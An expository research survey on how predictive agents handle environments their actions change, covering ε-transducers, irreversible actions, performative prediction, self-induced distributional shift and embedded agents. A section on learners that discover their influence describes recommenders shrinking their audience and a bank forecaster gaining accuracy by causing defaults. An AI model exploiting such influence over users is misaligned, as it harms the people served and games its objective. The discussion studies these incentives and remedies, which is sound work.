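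Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained agents' networks only to estimate the future reward of each action, without giving them the environment's hidden state. They measured the mutual information between the networks' memory and the correct beliefs about that state. During training, this information increased for the hidden variables that mattered for choosing actions and decreased for irrelevant ones. Agents with more information about the relevant variables tended to earn more reward.

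The agents thus seem to have dropped irrelevant information, much as the best controller for the tiger problem ignored the chiming clock. However, mutual information can be high even if the rest of the network can't easily use what the memory contains, so it doesn't show how the agent uses that information.

Richens and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the environment's full state, so it doesn't cover hidden states or beliefs about them.

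One can estimate an environment's transition probabilities by testing, for every state and action, which of two goals an agent chooses. Suppose an action succeeds 30% of the time, and the agent must choose between getting at most k successes in 100 attempts and getting more than k (the numbers here are derived). A perfect agent chooses the more likely goal, so its choice switches at k close to 30, which gives the success rate to within about one percentage point. The estimates are less precise if the agent makes mistakes.

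The theorem applies to agents with many goals. It doesn't cover the five-node controller for the tiger problem, because that controller has only one. The extraction uses only the agent's choices, so it doesn't show where the information is in the network, or whether the network stores it as a single model.

### A direct test of the ε-transducer

None of these experiments tests whether a transformer that chooses its own inputs represents the ε-transducer of its environment. They also don't show whether the network has the states needed to predict everything, only those needed to predict the environment's outputs, or only those needed to earn its reward.

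A small experiment could separate them (the design and its predictions are derived here). The environment would be the Odd Random channel, which copies its input when the number of 1s since the last 0 is even and outputs a random bit when it is odd. The channel's causal state is this parity. In two of the three training conditions, the inputs would come from a source that sends a 1 at every third step and fair coin flips in between, starting at a random point in its cycle. In the third, the network would choose the inputs itself and earn a point each time the channel outputs a 1.

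| Training condition | Parity in the channel | Position in the source's cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Predict inputs and outputs | Required | Required |
| Predict outputs only | Required | Not required |
| Choose inputs for reward | Not required | No source |

The reward condition doesn't require parity because always sending 1 is an optimal policy. The output is then certain to be 1 half the time and a fair coin flip the other half, so the policy averages 3/4 of a point per step.

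Researchers could train a separate network in each condition and probe for both quantities. The test histories should contain every combination of parity and cycle position equally often, because the two are correlated in the training data. A network might still store a quantity that its objective doesn't require, so the prediction is clearest for required quantities. A stricter test would be to shift an output predictor's activations from even to odd parity. The network should then switch from predicting a copy with certainty to predicting a coin toss.

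To test whether what a network has learned about the channel still holds when the input source changes, researchers could also replace the source with fair coin flips after training, without training the network further. A network with the channel's causal states should predict the outputs as accurately as before, but a network that learned the old source would predict the new inputs badly.

For language-model agents, the experiment also has to test how the model treats its own actions. The example of two file servers can test this, because the correct belief about which server is reliable depends on who chose the one that failed. Researchers could train one model on the engineer's transcripts and another on records of random choices, then give both the same text and probe for this belief. They could also train a third model on both kinds of record, each labeled with its author. If this model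 has learned the difference, changing only the label should change both its belief and its next choice of server.

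## When actions change the environment's rules

Replacing the input source after training leaves the channel unchanged, but outside the laboratory the channel may change too. A coding agent can delete a file that has no backup, and a user who catches a chatbot in one serious error may react differently to all its later replies.

Often an agent's actions affect its inputs while the environment's rules stay the same, as when a different query returns a different page. The ε-transducer fully describes this case. Other actions have irreversible effects. The rules are still fixed, and the ε-transducer still describes them, but a log may not contain enough information to learn them. Sometimes the rules change because users adapt, other agents learn or a developer retrains the model. A channel model built from last month's data can then be wrong this month.

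### Actions that nobody can undo

Suppose a user leaves for good with probability 0.1 after each bad reply and never leaves after a good one. This channel has two causal states, present and gone, and one fixed table describes it. The probability that a user is still present after 20 bad replies is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

A single user's log doesn't show this 12%, because it contains either messages throughout or messages followed by silence. However long the log runs, it contains on average only ten bad replies to a user who was still there. One user in ten leaves after the first bad reply, and that log alone would suggest that every bad reply drives people away. One in eight stays through 20, which would suggest that users leave after fewer than 5% of bad replies. Recording whether each of 1,000 users leaves after their first bad reply gives the rate to within about one percentage point (derived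 here).

If the bad replies continue, every user eventually leaves, so all logs look alike in the long run. But ergodicity fails when a run can end in more than one way. Suppose half the replies are bad, in random order, and each good reply has a 0.3 chance of turning the user into a subscriber who never leaves. Each reply then loses an undecided user with probability 0.05 and converts one with probability 0.15. Eventually 75% of users subscribe and the rest leave, so the share of time that any one user is present tends to 1 or 0 rather than 0.75 (derived here).

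Barnett and Crutchfield value ergodicity because it lets one run stand for the whole process when nobody can restart the system. Nobody can reset a user, and the nearest substitute is to observe many users, who aren't copies of each other. Suppose half of them leave with probability 0.2 after each bad reply and the other half never leave. The first bad reply drives away 10% of users. After 20 bad replies, about 99% of the remaining users are those who never leave, so the next bad reply drives away only 0.2% of them. A model retrained on the remaining conversations would learn that bad replies do almost no harm (derived here).

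Irreversible actions also make it dangerous to learn by experiment. To find all the causal states, an agent would have to test every input future, but it can try an irreversible input only once per run. Avoiding such inputs keeps the agent safe but leaves part of the channel unknown.

### Moving the change into the hidden state

The standard way to handle changing rules is to include whatever changes in the hidden state. Suppose the noisy wire's flip probability switches between 1/4 and 1/2 with probability 1/1,000 at each step. To an observer who expects one flip probability, the rules keep changing. Including the current flip probability in the hidden state gives a fixed channel with two hidden states, and the observer can then track that probability with the usual belief update.

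In general, let r be the rule in force, P_r its table of probabilities, and F the probability of the next rule. The enlarged transducer is

P(y, s′, r′ | x, s, r) = P_r(y, s′ | x, s) × F(r′ | r, x, y).

The repair works if F stays the same over time. F can depend on the agent's actions, so it can describe a user who becomes more suspicious after each mistake. It can also describe another agent that learns, if the hidden state includes everything its learning algorithm uses, such as its weights (derived here).

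Formally, enlarging the hidden state can always restore fixed rules, because the state can be the complete record of inputs and outputs. But that record never recurs, so observations at one step don't help estimate the probabilities at another. The enlarged state is useful only if it changes according to a rule that applies repeatedly, and the data contain enough of those changes to learn the rule.

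Including the rule in the hidden state can make the model much larger. If a channel has ten hidden states and five possible rules, the enlarged version has up to 50 states, and its table for each input-output pair grows from 100 entries to as many as 2,500. The number of causal states may be infinite, since an observer has to infer the rule from its effects. Learning how rules change also requires longer logs when the changes are rare. A million steps of the changing wire contain about 1,000 switches, but a million chat messages from a period with three model releases contain only three examples of how users react to a release (derived here).

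Some changes can't be undone, such as a user learning to recognise flattery. The repair then produces a fixed but irreversible channel and, as before, the change appears at most once in any one log.

### Forecasts that affect their own accuracy

A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions *performative*. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model, with parameters θ′, would have a lower loss on its own distribution, D(θ′).

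They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. We can adapt this to loans, using numbers derived here. Suppose that, for a certain kind of applicant, a forecast f makes the probability of default 0.6 + 0.2f, and the bank minimises squared error.

| Model | Forecast of default | Actual probability of default | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from a forecast of 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.1940 |
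| Performatively stable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.1833 |

Retraining moves the forecast from 0.70 to 0.74, then to 0.748, and so on towards 0.75, where the forecast matches the default rate. But the model with the lowest prediction loss exaggerates the risk. Its forecast is less accurate as a probability, but it raises the default rate further above 50%, which makes defaults easier to predict. The bank could therefore reduce its prediction loss by causing more defaults.

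Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data don't shift too much in response to the model. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly its gradient can change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Without the condition, retraining can cycle between models forever. Suppose a traffic jam happens exactly when its forecast probability is below 1/2, because drivers avoid roads where a jam is forecast. A model trained after a forecast of 0 predicts 1, the next predicts 0, and no stable model exists.

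Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, with a bound on the distance that grows with ε. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. One such case (derived here) is an investor who holds an amount θ of a share and makes a profit of yθ − θ²/2, where y is the price rise. Buying raises the price, so y = 0.75θ. An investor who treats the last price rise as fixed chooses θ = y, which is three quarters of the previous holding. The holding therefore shrinks towards zero, where it makes no profit, although a holding of any other size would make 0.25θ².

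Perdomo and colleagues' theorem also requires a lot of data when retraining uses samples instead of the exact distribution. The number of samples required in each round grows exponentially with the number of measured quantities. With ten quantities, halving the permitted error multiplies the required number of samples by about 1,000 (derived here).

In computational mechanics terms, D is a channel whose input is a whole model and whose output is a dataset. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at different times produces the same distribution, so this channel has no memory and only one causal state (derived here). The assumption fails if people remember earlier models, as when drivers stop trusting forecasts that were wrong last week. The hidden state should then include their trust. Perdomo and colleagues note that one can also recast any of these problems as reinforcement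 learning, but that this loses the structure that makes them tractable.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. This is compatible with the traffic example because accuracy here can be a property of many forecasts together. If a forecaster alternates between 0.49 and 0.51, a jam occurs every other day, so the forecasts are right on average to within a percentage point, but they don't help anyone choose a road (derived here). Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions of this kind are often undesirable. The stable loan forecast is another example, since it is accurate about defaults that it helps to cause.

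Later work has widened the idea. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, even includes adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly changes a model's input to change its output. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an overview of the field, points out that when predictions have consequences, both sides can use them to intervene. A firm can use the predictor to pursue its own aims, and individuals can change the data they supply to influence the outcome.

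### When a learner discovers its influence

A recommender system can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its users better, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines which learning algorithms adopt the second method. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Such a shift can be beneficial, as when a driver brakes in response to a collision warning and avoids the collision.

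One of their tests is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The reward depends on both:

| | Previous action: defect | Previous action: cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Defect now | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cooperate now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step. The goal was a short-sighted agent that considers only the current reward, because such an agent has no reason to influence its future inputs and should always defect.

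Simple short-sighted learners almost always defected. However, many learned to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards were the same, but selection favoured learners whose earlier actions had raised their later rewards. Cooperation emerged even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this may be because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so its current reward tends to be higher.

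The same correlation can mislead a learner without any selection. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward for each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. If a learner has mostly cooperated in some periods and mostly defected in others, its records mainly pair cooperation with a reward of 0 and defection with a reward of −1/2. Its reward estimates therefore favor cooperation, although defecting earns more after either previous action. As with the two servers, the learner treats its action as evidence about a state that the action didn't cause.

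The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically shrank to a single type of user. Population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the audience and its interests faster. At equal accuracy, learners trained this way caused more change than the others only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit their influence.

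One remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner between copies of the environment so that it doesn't benefit from its own earlier influence. It greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but worked poorly for the recommender.

The rules of the recommender simulation never change. A fixed law updates its hidden state, which contains each user type's loyalty and its interest in each type of article. With ten user types and ten article types, the hidden state has 110 numbers (derived here), but the recommender observes only the current user's type and the article clicked. Enlarging the state to include these numbers would explain the shift and improve predictions, but it wouldn't remove the incentive, and a recommender with access to the law could use it to shrink its audience more efficiently.

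### Language models and the people who use them

A language model's outputs can return to it as training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes this with a rule for updating the training distribution. Each round adds m new examples from people and k examples labelled by the latest model to the existing data. Some of its experiments measure toxicity and repetition in GPT-2 models when half of the new data comes from the model.

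The rule shows when such a loop stays under control (derived here). Suppose a model produces some trait, such as repetition, 10% more often than its training data does. If people and the model contribute equally to that data, the trait settles at about 1.11 times its human frequency. If the model exaggerates by 50%, the trait settles at twice that frequency. With no new human data, it becomes more common each round until it reaches its maximum frequency. The distribution changes every round according to a fixed law, so the enlarged state works well here.

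In that loop, people supply the same kind of data throughout. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which the language model also influences people's beliefs. One language model and N − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity. Each user combines noisy measurements with the model's estimate, while the model learns from the users' estimates. The users treat the model as an independent source, although its estimate is already based on theirs, so the users and the model count the same evidence repeatedly.

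The strength of the loop depends on two levels of trust. The model multiplies the confidence of each user's report by λ₁, and each user multiplies the model's confidence by λ₂. Confidence that starts with the model therefore returns to it multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the truth if this factor is at most 1, and almost surely don't if it is larger. At 0.9, each measurement counts about ten times in total, but early and late ones count almost equally, so the errors still average out. At 1.1, the weight of an early measurement grows about 14,000-fold after 100 trips around the loop, and later evidence can't correct it (derived here). With 100 users, λ₁ and λ₂ need only both exceed 0.1 to push the factor above 1, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust each source less as the group grows.

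Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 users with GPT-4.1-Nano. Another copy of the model read all their opinions on a topic and sent back a summary, which the users took to be expert advice. In a run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, two opposing camps nearly merged into one opinion after 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can produce agreement when users are instructed to trust the authority, but not how much real people would trust it.

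The evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts, although in some cases variety increased over time. A release also changes what the model can do and who uses it, so a drop at that date is only weak evidence for the loop. As with the departing users, separating these causes would require comparing groups that received different models at the same time.

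### Agentic information theory

To detect such changes, an agent needs something to monitor. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) treats an agent as a transducer that receives observations and produces a running series of measurements, called *information processes*. One of these is surprise, −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to the latest symbol. Its long-run average is the entropy rate, which is 2/3 of a bit for the Golden Mean Process.

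A second measurement is the "degree of meaning" of a symbol, defined as −log₂ of the probability of the causal state it leads to. In the Golden Mean Process, a 1 has 0.585 bits of meaning and a 0 has 1.585. Crutchfield and Jurgens prove that the average degree of meaning equals the statistical complexity, which is 0.918 bits here. The name overstates what the quantity measures, which is only how rare the resulting state is.

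The paper's main results concern ergodicity. If the environment is stationary and ergodic, and the agent calculates its measurements from a finite window of observations, then the measurements are too. An agent can therefore estimate their averages from a single run. The paper extends this to causal states by treating them as functions of a finite window, which isn't correct for the Even Process, where the relevant past can be arbitrarily long. The conclusion still holds, because applying the same rule to the whole past at every step also preserves stationarity and ergodicity (derived here).

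These averages could reveal that the rules have changed. Crutchfield and Jurgens consider an agent that uses the Golden Mean model in the wrong environment. If the symbols come from the Even Process, the agent eventually sees two 0s in a row, which it considered impossible. Its surprise is infinite, and it returns to its starting state. An alternating sequence of 0s and 1s never produces an impossible symbol, but it lowers the average surprise from 2/3 to 1/2 of a bit (derived here). The agent can interpret this drop only because every long run under the old rules would have the same average.

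Despite the paper's title, its agent takes no actions that affect the environment. The environment is stationary and the agent's model is fixed, so the passive-observer assumption holds. Crutchfield and Jurgens say they have addressed only half of the problem and leave ε-transducers for channels to a later paper. Some of the theory applies directly to an agent that does act. If the whole loop of actions and observations is stationary and ergodic, the agent's measurements are too, because they are functions of that loop (derived here). The remaining question is when a loop has these properties. A loop does not have both if its users may either leave or subscribe for good, or if a developer keeps improving the model.

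### An agent inside the world it predicts

Enlarging the hidden state requires deciding how much to include. If other agents learn from the agent's behaviour, their states depend on its policy, and its policy depends on its predictions of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that predicts a *universe* consisting of the environment, the other agents and the agent itself, including how they all learn. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

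The agent begins with a set of possible universes, each with a weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If the set contains the true universe, a condition called a *grain of truth*, the agent's predictions converge to the correct probabilities. The universe need not be stationary or ergodic. The agent's combined prediction gives every history at least w times its true probability, where w is the initial weight of the true universe. Its expected total excess loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits, even over an endless interaction. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is 100 bits (derived here).

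This solves the problem of changing rules in principle, but not that of irreversible actions, because the guarantee covers only the history that occurs. An agent that has driven a user away will soon predict perfectly that the user won't reply, but it won't learn what would have made the user stay.

The grain of truth is also hard to achieve. An agent that considers all computable universes can't itself be computable, so it would leave out its own universe. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. The resulting agent can't be built, but it serves as an ideal for comparison.

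Because the agent predicts itself, it can learn about others from its own choices. Suppose two copies of one program play a game. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. An agent that believes the other will make the same choice with probability c expects 3c points from cooperating and 5 − 4c from defecting, so cooperation is better when c exceeds 5/7 (derived here). This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, which treats an action as evidence about the world. Under *causal decision theory*, which counts only an action's effects, the agent should defect, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential approach for embedded agents, but philosophers still disagree about it.

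An embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence about a copy's choice because the program they share is a common cause of both. This is consistent with the rule that a model shouldn't treat its own choices as evidence, which concerned a model that chose a server at random but interpreted the choice as if an informed engineer had made it. In a universe that correctly describes the model as the one choosing, the choice has no connection to the server's reliability, so the embedded agent makes the right update. In both cases the agent needs a correct account of why it acted (derived here).

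Meulemans and colleagues see today's language models as a practical counterpart to embedded agents because pretraining teaches them to predict actions and observations together. But in reinforcement learning, developers usually use the pretrained predictor only to initialize the policy. Training then rewards what worked in past interactions, which may be a poor guide when users and other agents are also changing.

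Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, interacting embedded agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, though those beliefs can be wrong about actions that no agent takes. For example, two copies of an agent might defect forever, each believing that the other would defect even if it cooperated itself. Their predictions would all come true, and neither would find out what happens after it cooperates (derived here).
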